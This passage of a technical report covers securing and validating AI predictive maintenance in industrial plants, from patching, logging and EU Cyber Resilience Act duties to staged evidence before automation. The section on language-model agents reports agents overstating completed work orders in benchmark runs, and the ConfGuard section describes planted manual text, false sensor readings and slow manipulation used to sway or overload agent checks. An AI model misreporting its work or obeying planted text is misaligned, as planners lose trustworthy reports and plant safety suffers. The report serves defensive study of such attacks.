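For a monitoring gateway, production is rarely a good reason to delay a security update. A restart interrupts monitoring for a few minutes, which hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks, and the pump keeps running if the gateway cannot control it. Updating a controller or a protection system may mean stopping the machine. Waiting for the next planned shutdown then makes sense as long as

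cost of an extra shutdown > days of waiting × daily chance of an attack × loss from an attack

Suppose an extra shutdown to patch a flaw costs $200,000, an attack through that flaw would cost $5 million, and the chance of such an attack is 0.02% a day. Each day of waiting then has an expected cost of $1,000, so waiting for the next planned shutdown costs less than an extra one if it is under 200 days away. If attacks become four times as likely, the limit falls to 50 days, and the next planned shutdown may be later than that.

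AI is likely to lower the limit. Once a manufacturer releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw, and AI tools can speed this up. The Canadian centre warns that attackers can use AI to attack faster and more often, though it gives no figures. The hackers who were looking for Siemens controllers in August 2026 already used AI-assisted tools to write their scripts. Scripts also let attackers repeat a method quickly. CERT Polska concluded from the timing of the commands that the attackers at the heat and power plant had automated their changes to ten network devices.

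An unpatched controller therefore needs other protection, such as blocking the affected service at the firewall. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the gateways, the fix may have to go from the first group to the whole fleet within a day or two. That leaves no time to count alarms for a week, so security fixes should be released separately from model updates.

### Keeping logs where an attacker cannot erase them

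The Canadian guidance recommends logging logins, errors, lost connections and information about the model, such as how often it runs and its confidence scores. It also lists firmware and model hashes, attestation results and the condition of the sensors. These records can help an investigator tell a worn bearing from a loose sensor or a replaced model. The gateway should also save the raw readings for each alarm so that an engineer can run the model on them again. One 1,024-sample frame from three axes takes only about 6 KB.

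Each device should send its log entries elsewhere soon after the events they record, because a factory reset may destroy any entries still stored on it. If a gateway records 100 entries of 200 bytes each per day, it accumulates about 840 KB over six weeks offline, which it can store until it reconnects. At that rate, the whole fleet produces about 20 MB a day.

The Canadian centre also advises signing the logs. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, a missing entry leaves a hash that doesn't match. An attacker who controls the gateway can still sign false entries from then on. But they cannot change the copies already on the server if it accepts only additions and its administrator accounts are different from the gateway's. An alarm should also go off when a gateway stops sending logs, since an attacker may switch logging off.

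Records from other equipment can help when a device's own log is lost, as the mobile operator's did in Poland. A plant can prepare by keeping its devices' clocks synchronised, so that investigators can match times across logs, and by asking the mobile operator how long it stores its records.

### Retired, lost and stolen devices

A discarded gateway can still contain passwords, a maintenance model and months of production data. A factory reset may not remove them, just as one failed to erase the login history on the Polish wind farm's router. Overwriting the files is also unreliable, because flash memory often moves data and leaves old copies behind.

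The Canadian centre recommends cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key and so makes all copies of the data unreadable. This works only if the device encrypted its data from the start and nobody kept another copy of the key. Staff should then confirm the erasure, record it and cancel the device's credentials. If a device is too damaged to start, or holds very sensitive data, they should physically destroy its storage.

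The centre advises wiping stolen devices remotely and cancelling their access immediately. The wipe fails if the thief keeps the device offline, but the plant can cancel access without connecting to the device. A gateway sent away for repair carries the same risks as a discarded one, so staff should wipe it first if it still works.

### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

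| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of it | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Reports go through a single online platform to ENISA and the national incident-response teams. The act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. It sets no deadline in hours for this, so a plant should give each supplier a contact address that somebody reads every day.

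Most of the act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised changes to programs and settings, a record of relevant activity, and a way to delete all data permanently. These requirements do not mention secure boot or attestation, so a buyer who wants them should put them in the contract.

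Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates and, where technically feasible, keep them separate from new features. Automatic updates will be the default where appropriate, but users will be able to postpone them or opt out, which matters for a controller that cannot restart during production. The support period must reflect how long the product is likely to be in use, and for most products it must be at least five years. Five years would be hard to justify for a vibration monitor that plants usually keep for 15. Manufacturers must also state the month and year when support ends, so buyers will be able to compare products before they choose.

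The first technical standard to support the act, which sets out general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The EU may simplify incident reporting by companies under its digital laws, but the reporting duties above had not changed by late October 2026. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want national reporting portals instead of the single EU portal the European Commission proposed. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. A separate change aligned the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act from 2 August 2026,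 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The design and update requirements will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date, so many of the gateways and monitors now in plants will never have to meet these requirements. The act also does not require plants to install the updates they receive.

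## From a prediction to an automatic maintenance decision

A gateway that runs the right software and model can still report a failing pump as healthy. The harm depends on what the plant lets software do with that report. A planner who reads it can weigh it against other evidence, but if software cancels an inspection because of it, nobody may look at the pump until it fails.

### What each step of automation permits

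| What the software does | New harm if the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|
| Shows a score | Staff may trust a healthy score and look less closely |
| Recommends a job or a delay | Staff may approve bad advice without checking it |
| Raises a work order | Needless work can injure people or damage a healthy machine |
| Postpones or cancels scheduled work | A missed fault keeps growing and nobody looks for it |
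| Stops the machine | A sudden loss of flow, cooling or power can endanger the rest of the plant |

A plant can choose a different level of automation for each machine. It might let software raise work orders for cheap fans but only show a score for the main turbine.

Stopping a machine because of a suspected fault can create a hazard. In a podcast on safety standards, the consultancy Kenexis describes a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, and in some refinery units the escaping material could kill people. A model that stopped the feed pump because of a suspected bearing fault would cause this loss of flow.

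A technician sent out on a needless work order finds nothing wrong and can report the model's mistake. If an inspection is wrongly cancelled, there is no such report, so the plant may learn of the mistake only when the machine breaks.

### Why cancelling inspections matters most

Suppose a model misses 10% of developing faults and a scheduled inspection independently misses 20%. The share that escapes both is

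0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If software cancels the inspection whenever the model classifies a machine as healthy, 10% of developing faults are missed. In a plant with 50 developing faults a year, that means five missed faults instead of one, although the model is no worse than before.

Keeping inspections for the machines that the model flags does not catch the faults it misses, because those faults are on machines it classifies as healthy. For example, if 1,000 machines are due for inspection and 20 have a developing fault, the model might flag 18 of those 20, along with 10 healthy machines. The software would then cancel inspections for the other 972 machines, including the two with missed faults.

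Cancelling inspections can still make economic sense. Inspecting all 972 machines would find 1.6 faults on average, or about one per 600 inspections. At the $2,000 per inspection used earlier, each fault found would cost about $1.2 million. That is far too much to prevent a $100,000 breakdown, but it is worth paying if at least one in about 120 such faults would lead to a $150 million fire like the one at Deer Park. A plant should therefore consider the worst result of a missed fault, as well as the model's accuracy, when deciding which inspections software may cancel.

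CISA and ASD's ACSC overlook this risk in their fictional planning exercise for a generator. The only risk they list there is that a wrong prediction could lead to premature replacement, which is the cheaper of the two mistakes.

The 2% figure also assumes that the model and the inspection fail for different reasons. If the technician's "inspection" consists of reading a trend chart from the same vibration sensor, a bad sensor defeats both. Suppose half of the model's missed faults come from bad readings, and the technician misses all of these and 20% of the rest. The share that escapes is then

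0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 6%

This is three times the figure for independent checks. An attacker who falsifies the sensor's readings could defeat both checks. Having a technician take readings with a handheld meter, listen to the pump and look for leaks restores much of the independence. The checks still share some weaknesses. For example, both can miss a fault that shows only under heavy load if the pump is lightly loaded during both.

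Inspections also show how good the model is. If software cancels them for every machine with a healthy score, the plant discovers missed faults only when machines break down, and its 10% estimate slowly goes out of date.

### Why safety functions must not depend on the model

A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a dangerous event, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure is too high. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment carrying out these actions when needed. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) presents IEC 61511 as the version of that standard for the process industries. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which combine sensors, a logic unit and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state.

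The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, a function that acts only occasionally may fail at most 10% of the times the plant needs it. The limit is 1% at SIL 2 and 0.1% at SIL 3. A maintenance model that misses 10% of faults would barely reach the lowest level, and the tests on unseen bearings suggest that many models would do worse.

A plant may count some protection outside the safety system towards its risk reduction, but IEC 61511 limits how much. According to Kenexis, whose president sits on a committee that develops the standard, a plant may count a protective function in the ordinary control system as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. To do so, it must test the function regularly, protect it against tampering, control changes to it, and keep it independent of both the original failure and the other protective layers.

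Independence between control and safety functions matters for the same reason as in the inspection example. If a control function fails 10% of the time, a safety function fails 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.1% of the time. If both also rely on one sensor that fails 2% of the time, they fail together at least 2% of the time, or at least 20 times as often.

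The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group, says that separation between the control and safety systems has to cover sensors, wiring, logic and final devices such as valves. Separation reduces shared failures, improves security and makes the safety system easier to assess. It also leaves engineers free to change the control system, which changes far more often than the safety system. This freedom is especially important for maintenance models, because if a safety function relied on one, every retraining would reopen the safety assessment.

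An earlier edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003), let plants use some general-purpose controllers in SIL 2 functions based on past experience, but only if the controllers used no artificial intelligence. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Even for equipment with no rated safety level, Britain's workplace safety regulator asks for independence between control and safety "wherever reasonably practicable" (HSE, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*).

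Maintenance software can weaken a safety function without any connection to it, by postponing its tests. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, so staff have to test it to find out whether it has stuck. If such failures occur at a rate of *λ* a year and staff test the valve every *T* years, the average chance that it fails when needed is roughly

*λ* × *T* / 2

With 0.015 failures a year and a yearly test, the average chance that the valve fails when needed is 0.75%, which is good enough for SIL 2. If software postpones the test by a year, the average over the two years is 1.5%, which meets only SIL 1. A vibration model for the pump has no information about the valve, but the same planning system may schedule both the pump's maintenance and the valve's test. Repairs to safety equipment also have deadlines. Where a safety system can tolerate one fault, the 2003 edition of the IEC standard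 let the process continue during the repair, but required action to make the process safe if the repair took longer than the safety calculation assumed. The planning system should therefore lock safety tests and repairs so that maintenance software cannot move them.

### When human approval is a real check

Requiring a person to approve each decision helps only if that person sometimes catches mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a planner might approve a needless repair, or a technician might walk past a noisy pump because its status is green. Frequent false alarms can instead make people rely on the system too little, as they did at the DuPont plant.

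The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Maintenance software could easily create the same problem if approving a postponement takes one click but rejecting it means writing a reason and finding a technician.

Experienced staff may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy changed their judgement after AI advice 6.5% of the time,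 compared with 12.1% for the general public. However, a low rate can also mean that people ignore correct advice.

Loss of skill is harder to measure. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output with their own senses and with separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Maintenance is different from office work, but an engineer who only approves a model's diagnoses probably gets less practice at making them.

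Independent checking appears to be the best remedy. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which the most effective designs got people to verify the output for themselves. In the earlier example, the model misses 10% of faults. If a planner sees only the model's own chart and catches one wrong cancellation in ten, 9% of faults still escape. If the planner instead sends a technician who independently finds 80% of the faults the model missed, only 2% escape, but the plant has then done the inspection it meant to cancel. A planner's approval is therefore a weak substitute for an inspection unless the planner has separate evidence, such as a recent oil test.

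*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. An explanation such as "Vibration at 90 Hz has doubled since March" is easy to check against a separate reading, while a list of the network's most influential inputs is not.

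Approval also takes time. A planner with 200 postponements to review in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If nobody answers a request, the scheduled inspection should go ahead. A plant can test whether approval works by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong and recording whether the planner rejects it, as long as someone stops any resulting job before it reaches a technician.

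### Agents that read manuals and issue work orders

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out. A maintenance agent might read a remaining-life estimate, look up the repair procedure in a manual, check the stock of spare parts and raise a work order. Arunkumar and colleagues report that such agents are already in common use. Because the agent acts on what it reads, a wrong or planted passage in a manual can change its decision even when the sensor readings are accurate.

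*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 tasks about cooling and ventilation equipment in data centres. The best agent in the main comparison completed 65%. Two smaller models did well at reading sensors and matching them to faults, but completed only 2 and 7 of 36 work-order tasks. The paper also reports 122 cases among about 881 runs in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In a plant, such an error could lead a planner to believe that a repair is scheduled when no work order exists.

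The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), agents mostly fail when they have to count items across documents, combine several sources or work out how machines are connected. Deciding whether to postpone a pump's repair can require all three, for example to check whether its spare is also out of service.

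A stronger model did better in a different test, *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 99 tasks on equipment such as engines, bearings, motors and batteries. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 80.8% of the tasks, but only 25% without its specialised diagnostic tools. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. The completion rate was 84.1% on familiar kinds of task and 42.7% when the agent had to transfer from bearings to motors. *PHMForge* mentions 85% as a common industry threshold for unsupervised use. That threshold means little without knowing the consequences of the failures, since the other 15% could be badly formatted reports or cancelled repairs.

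The newest models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, but a stronger model can still misjudge which source to trust. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent language models data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. The models diagnosed each run first on their own, then again with the answer from a small specialist model trained on the same process.

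| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model that also saw the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always choosing whichever of the two was right | 92.8% |

The plant would have done better to use the specialist alone. When only the specialist was right, the language models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. They switched away from a correct answer of their own much less often, in 15 of 99 cases.

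Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help. When Kim also reminded them of their own first answer, they never abandoned it when it was correct, but they failed to adopt 73% of the specialist's corrections. People are less likely to follow bad advice if they decide before seeing it, but a similar procedure made these models reject good advice.

Kim chose a specialist model that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. In similar tests on bearing data, the combination rarely beat the better of its two sources. A plant should therefore take the diagnosis directly from the specialist model and let the agent handle the paperwork, unless tests on the plant's own machines show that the combination is more accurate.

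### Checking an agent with physics and a fixed rule

ConfGuard, which Arunkumar and colleagues published in November 2026, places two checks around a maintenance agent, neither of which uses a language model. The first assumes that a machine's remaining life cannot rise without a repair. It takes earlier accepted estimates, subtracts the cycles used since each was made, and compares the new estimate with the result. If the earlier estimates imply that an engine has 70 cycles left and the tolerance is 18 cycles, a new estimate of 85 passes, but one of 95 goes to a person. An estimate that has fallen implausibly fast also goes to a person. After a real repair, staff would have to restart the history of estimates.

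The second check compares the urgency of the agent's work order with a fixed rule. The rule uses the conformal interval around the estimate, which for the simplest engine data is plus or minus 27.9 cycles:

- maintain now if the upper end is below 25 cycles
- take no action if the lower end is above 60 cycles
- inspect in all other cases

For the earlier example of 70 cycles, with its interval of about 42 to 98, the rule calls for an inspection. If the agent orders immediate maintenance, ConfGuard rejects the order, lets the agent try once more and then passes the case to a person.

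The published rule is flawed because it orders immediate maintenance only when the upper end of the interval is below 25 cycles, which requires an estimate below about −3. An engine estimated to have 5 cycles left would therefore get an inspection instead. Other calculations in the paper imply that the software used the lower end of the interval, in which case it would order immediate maintenance once the estimate fell below about 53 cycles. Before adopting the rule, a plant should test it on machines close to failure.

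The table compares the first check with a simpler one that only tests whether an estimate lies within a fixed range. The last two columns give the share of readings at which an attacker with one chance to shift the estimate could change the decision unnoticed. In each pair, the simpler check comes first and ConfGuard second.

| Data | Normal readings ConfGuard sent to a person | Failing machine made to look healthy | Healthy machine made to look close to failure |
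|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated engines, one operating condition | 2.7% | 15.1% → 0% | 52.9% → 4.6% |
| 248 simulated engines, six operating conditions | 3.0% | 80.8% → 9.9% | 22.1% → 3.8% |
| Compressed-air unit on a Porto metro train | 7.5% | 50.0% → 18.3% | 99.8% → 10.4% |

The target was to send no more than 5% of normal readings to a person. ConfGuard exceeded this limit on the metro data, the only data in the test from a real machine, where two recorded failures were too few to calibrate the check properly.

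The team tested both checks with an agent built on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, using 300 cases from the simpler engine data for each type of attack. Even without an attack, the agent's first answer broke the urgency rule in 41% of cases. Four other small models broke it in 46% to 65% of cases, mostly by requesting an inspection when the rule required something more definite. All five corrected their answers on the second try. Since the rule already determines the right urgency, a plant could fill in that field directly from the rule and have the agent write the rest of the work order.

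Planted text changed the urgency in 29% of cases when written instructions were the agent's only protection, and in none with ConfGuard. The zero is a result of the design, because the software rejects any urgency that differs from the one the rule gives. Attacks using false sensor readings succeeded in 54% of cases without ConfGuard and 12% with it. ConfGuard sent 8% of normal cases to a person in these tests, more than in the table, because the engines had already begun to wear and the estimates for them were less steady.

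Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the average cost per decision from the costs given earlier: $50,000 for a missed failure, $200 for a needless job and $45 for a planner's review. ConfGuard averaged $6.90 per decision in normal use. When an attacker combined planted text with false readings, its average was $55, compared with $587 for the agent with written instructions alone. These figures exclude the cost of inspections, so a cautious agent would cost more in a plant than they suggest.

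The two checks need to be used together. Used alone, the urgency rule raised the success rate of false sensor readings from 54% to 88%. The agent had sometimes responded to a false estimate by asking for an inspection, but the rule forced it to order the action that matched the estimate.

The defence is still vulnerable to slow manipulation, because it judges each new estimate against those it has already accepted. An attacker who works slowly could still make healthy engines look close to failure at 64% of readings. Resetting the reference only at human inspections reduced this to 48% when inspections took place every 25 cycles, but the figure was 66% when they took place every 50. Letting software cancel inspections would therefore also weaken this defence.

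ConfGuard does not check the other details of a work order, so an agent can still order the wrong part, send a technician without the right certificate or choose the wrong time. Planted text caused such errors in 16% of cases, compared with 18% without ConfGuard. Adding a check on where each detail came from stopped all of these errors, but 24% of those cases then went to a person.

An attacker can also try to overload the planners instead of changing a decision. In one test, false readings sent 96% of cases to a person. A plant needs a rule for what happens when planners cannot keep up, and the safest one is to leave all scheduled inspections in place until they can.

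## Evidence needed before automation

If scheduled inspections are the fallback when planners cannot keep up, a plant needs good evidence before it lets software postpone or cancel them. The evidence has to be specific to the decision and the machines involved. A model might be good enough to suggest inspections of a cooling fan but miss too many faults to be trusted to cancel inspections of a naphtha pump. The plan below gives the software more authority in stages, and one named person decides at each stage whether to continue.

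| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Define the decision | Written limits, the worst outcome and the highest acceptable miss rate | Process safety engineer |
| Test on unseen machines | Missed faults and false alarms for each type of fault | Reliability engineer |
| Inject faults and false readings on a test bench | The result of every test, including failed ones | Instrument engineer |
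| Shadow running | Predictions compared with breakdowns and with what technicians found | Reliability engineer |
| Recommendations | Proof that planners reject bad advice | Maintenance manager |
| Limited automatic action | Regular results, with no condition for withdrawal met | Plant manager |

A plant may use other job titles, but the person who decides should not work for the supplier. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies, recommends that operators test AI in a similar order, first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. The guidance does not specify how many failures a model must detect or how long each stage should last.

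### Defining the decision and its worst outcome

"Use AI for predictive maintenance" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "For these 40 pumps, the software may postpone each pump's two-yearly overhaul once, by up to three months, if the pump has had no alarm in the past 30 days." Engineers can then work out what happens if the software is wrong, where the worst outcome for a pump that moves flammable liquid is a fire.

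The worst outcome determines how many faults the model may miss. Suppose that:

- 5% of pumps due for an overhaul have a developing fault
- 30% of the faults that the model misses cause a failure during the three extra months
- one failure in 1,000 starts a fire, because a protection system stops the pump and a remote valve shuts off the liquid
- the plant accepts a fire risk of one in 200,000 for each postponement

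The highest acceptable miss rate is then

0.000005 / (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.001) = 33%

Without the protection system and the valve, one failure in 100 might start a fire, and the limit falls to 3.3%. The same model could therefore be acceptable for one pump but not for the next one. The inputs are estimates, so the process safety engineer should record where each one came from.

### Unseen machines and a test bench

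The next stage tests the model on recordings from pumps not used in training. The developer should choose the model's settings without looking at these recordings. Vieira and colleagues recommend using a separate validation set to choose the settings, then evaluating the final model once on the test data. A supplier that adjusts the alarm threshold after seeing the test results needs recordings from different pumps for the next test.

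The reliability engineer also has to define a miss. If a repair takes 20 days to arrange, an alarm 10 days before the failure comes too late and should count as a miss.

Staff can connect a real sensor and gateway to a spare pump and make each one fail on purpose to see how the whole system behaves. Recordings cannot show this.

| What staff do | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Fit bearings and seals with increasing damage | An alarm while there is still time for a repair |
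| Repeat one reading, or replay last week's | A sensor warning instead of a healthy score |
| Raise the vibration readings by 1% a day | An alarm before the vibration doubles |
| Loosen the sensor, or change its sampling rate | A warning that the score is unreliable |
| Disconnect the gateway for three days | No postponement during the gap |
| Install an old model, or the wrong scaling constants | The gateway rejects the files |

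In every test, the scheduled work must stay in place whenever the software lacks valid data.

### How many failures are enough

Even a perfect record proves little if few machines have failed. If a model misses a share *p* of faults and the faults are independent, its chance of detecting all of *n* faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

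(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 20 failures without a miss, the plant can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 15%. The table shows how many failures it takes to show a lower rate.

| Misses in the test | To show a rate under 10% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 failures | 59 | 299 |
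| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Evidence takes longest to collect where a mistake would do the most harm, because the acceptable miss rate is lowest there. A site with six failures a year would need about ten years to show a miss rate under 5%, and 50 years to show one under 1%. The pump with a limit of 33% needs eight failures without a miss, which takes about 16 months. The pump with a limit of 3.3% needs 89 such failures, which takes almost 15 years.

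Even a model that misses only 1% of faults has a 45% chance of failing such a test, because it must detect 59 in a row. The plant could allow one miss in 93 failures instead, but it has to choose the rule before the test starts. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a supplier tries ten versions that each miss 5% of faults, and tests each on a different set of 59 failures, there is a 39% chance that at least one version passes.

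The formula also assumes that the failures are independent. Five pumps that fail because their bearings came from the same bad batch provide little more evidence than one. A good overall result can also hide a weakness in detecting one type of failure. If 50 of the 59 failures were in bearings and nine in seals, the nine seal failures show only that the miss rate for seals is below 28%.

### Pooled fleets, seeded faults and simulation

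Few plants can wait ten years, so they need other evidence. The quickest way to collect records of real failures is to pool them from similar sites. Twenty sites with six failures a year each would record 120 a year, enough to reach 59 in six months and 299 in two and a half years.

However, the result is an average over all the sites. A pooled miss rate of 5% could mean 5% everywhere, or 0% at 18 sites and 50% at the other two. A site's own failures can help rule out the second case. If the model missed half of the faults at a site, six failures there would have a 98% chance of including at least one miss. Six failures without a miss are therefore good evidence against a miss rate that high, although by themselves they only show that the rate is below 39%. The pooled test should also use sites that contributed no training data.

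Staff can create faults on purpose, as on the test bench, and collect 59 examples in weeks. These seeded faults also show how severe the damage must be before the model raises an alarm. But deliberate damage differs from natural wear, and the Paderborn tests showed that a model can perform much better on one than on the other. Detecting a large seeded fault is therefore only weak evidence that a model will detect natural wear, though missing one is a strong reason to reject the model.

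Simulation has a similar limit. A simulator can produce 10,000 failures overnight, and the formula would then give a bound of 0.03%, but that figure applies only to simulated pumps. If the simulator leaves out corrosion, more runs will not show whether the model detects it. Simulation is better suited to testing whether the software follows its rules, such as never postponing an overhaul twice.

A plant can also count faults that technicians find before a machine breaks. In the plant described earlier, with 50 developing faults a year, the model missed 10% and inspections missed 20%. Inspections find 40 faults a year, so reaching 59 takes about 18 months. If the model and the inspections miss faults for different reasons, technicians find four of the five faults that the model missed, and the measured miss rate of 4 in 40 matches the model's actual rate of 10%.

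If a model misses four of 40 faults, its true miss rate is 10%. If two of those misses come from bad readings that also mislead the technicians, inspections find only 38 faults, of which the model missed two, and the measured miss rate is 5.3%. Counting breakdowns as well corrects the underestimate, because faults that both the model and the technicians miss usually lead to a breakdown.

Engineers can combine these kinds of evidence but should not add up the numbers and treat, for example, 10 real failures, 20 seeded faults and 29 simulated ones as 59 real failures.

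### Shadow running

In shadow running, a model makes predictions on live data, but nothing acts on them. The software records what it would have done, such as "postpone the overhaul of pump 12", in a log that nobody can change later. The overhaul still goes ahead on schedule. When technicians open the pump, they record the condition of each part without knowing what the model predicted.

Planners should not see the predictions either. If a planner orders a pump repair because of a prediction, nobody learns whether the pump would have failed, and the technician may look harder for a fault. But the reliability engineer should see warnings of dangerous failures, because the plant cannot ignore them for the sake of a test. The engineer should be able to order an inspection, and its result then counts as part of the test.

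Because faulty pumps are rare, overall accuracy is misleading here too, and the plant has to count how many of the faulty pumps would have had their overhauls postponed by the model. If the plant overhauls 20 pumps a year and 5% of pumps have a developing fault, it would find only about one faulty pump a year through overhauls, so most of the evidence on faults the model misses has to come from breakdowns, inspections and other sites.

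Shadow running provides evidence on false alarms much sooner. Forty pumps checked daily produce 14,600 machine-days in a year, enough to reveal a high false-alarm rate and whether a few pumps cause most of the alarms. Shadow running also reveals missing data and changes that nobody put in the test plan. The run should include a summer and a winter, the normal range of speeds and loads, and several repairs. If the supplier updates the model during the run, the earlier results are for a different model.

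### From recommendations to limited automatic action

At the recommendation stage, the software proposes a postponement and a planner decides. The maintenance manager needs to know whether planners catch bad advice, and the plant can test this by giving them deliberately wrong recommendations. If they reject all 14 out of 14, the same calculation as before gives 95% confidence that they catch at least 80% of such recommendations.

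Acting on recommendations hides some of the model's mistakes. After technicians replace a bearing, they can't observe whether it would have failed, so they should keep the old one and check it for wear. Continuing to inspect a random sample of machines that the model classifies as healthy also helps, but a small sample can easily miss rare faults. In the earlier example, the software cancelled 972 inspections, including two on machines with missed faults. Inspecting a random 10% of those machines would have only about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the faults.

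Automation should begin with decisions that staff can easily reverse. The software might first request extra inspections and later postpone an overhaul once, within the limits set at the start. The planning system should enforce these limits so that a model error cannot override them.

The plant also needs to limit how many overhauls the software can postpone at the same time, because they all become due at once if the plant withdraws the software's permission to postpone them. A maintenance team that can fit in two extra overhauls a month needs three months to catch up on six, so the software should never have more than six postponed at a time.

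The plant manager should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the software starts to act:

- If a pump fails during a postponement, or a technician finds serious damage, automatic postponement stops for all pumps of that type until someone has explained the miss.
- If the model, the sensor or a major part of the pump changes, that pump returns to shadow running.
- If readings are missing for two days, or the speed or load leaves the tested range, the original overhaul date applies again.
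- If the alarm rate doubles over a month, the software can only recommend.
- After 12 months, the permission ends unless the plant manager renews it.

A plant that stops using a model after a single missed fault will sometimes stop a good one. With six failures a year, a model that misses 5% of faults has a 26% chance of at least one miss in a year, while one that misses 33% has a 91% chance. Waiting for a second miss cuts these chances to 3% and 65%, so the plant would stop fewer good models but keep more bad ones. For pumps that can cause a fire, one miss should be enough to stop using the model.

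### A safety case for postponing a pump overhaul

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. This lets engineers who disagree identify the claim they doubt, which is harder to do with a folder of test reports.

For the 40 pumps, the main claim could be that postponing an overhaul once, by up to three months, adds a fire risk of no more than one in 200,000. The table lists the claims this depends on.

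| Claim | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 33% of faults on these pumps | Tests on unseen pumps, pooled failures, shadow running | A type of pump or fault that the tests did not cover |
| The readings are genuine and come from the right pump | Device checks, monthly comparison with a handheld meter | A sensor on the wrong pump, or false readings between comparisons |
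| The other overhaul tasks can wait | A list of every task and the fault it prevents | Corrosion or seal wear that does not affect vibration |
| Other equipment limits the harm from a failure | Tests of the protection system and the shut-off valve | A shared sensor, or an overdue valve test |
| The software cannot exceed its limits | Attempts to postpone twice, or without valid data | A manual change in the planning system |

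The claim about the miss rate is the most likely to be wrong. As the bearing tests showed, a model that scores well may do worse on new machines, and a site has too few failures to reveal this quickly. If the model missed 60% of faults on these pumps, the fire risk for each postponement would rise to about one in 110,000, almost twice the limit. Pooled data make such a high miss rate less likely, but each site still has to check that its pumps, sensors and speeds resemble those in the pool.

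Engineers can settle the claim about the other overhaul tasks much sooner by going through the task list. If the overhaul includes measuring the thickness of the pump casing, a vibration model gives no reason to delay that job. The plant can measure the casing on schedule and postpone only the bearing work.

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look mainly for evidence that supports their case. Someone outside the project should try to disprove each claim. The plant also has to reopen the safety case when the evidence changes, for example after a missed fault or a new model version.

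### What CISA and its partners recommend

Nine agencies from seven countries published the voluntary guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. They advise operators to learn how AI can fail, check whether an established tool would do the job, set up testing and clear responsibilities, and prepare a way to run the plant without the AI. CISA and its partners stress that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

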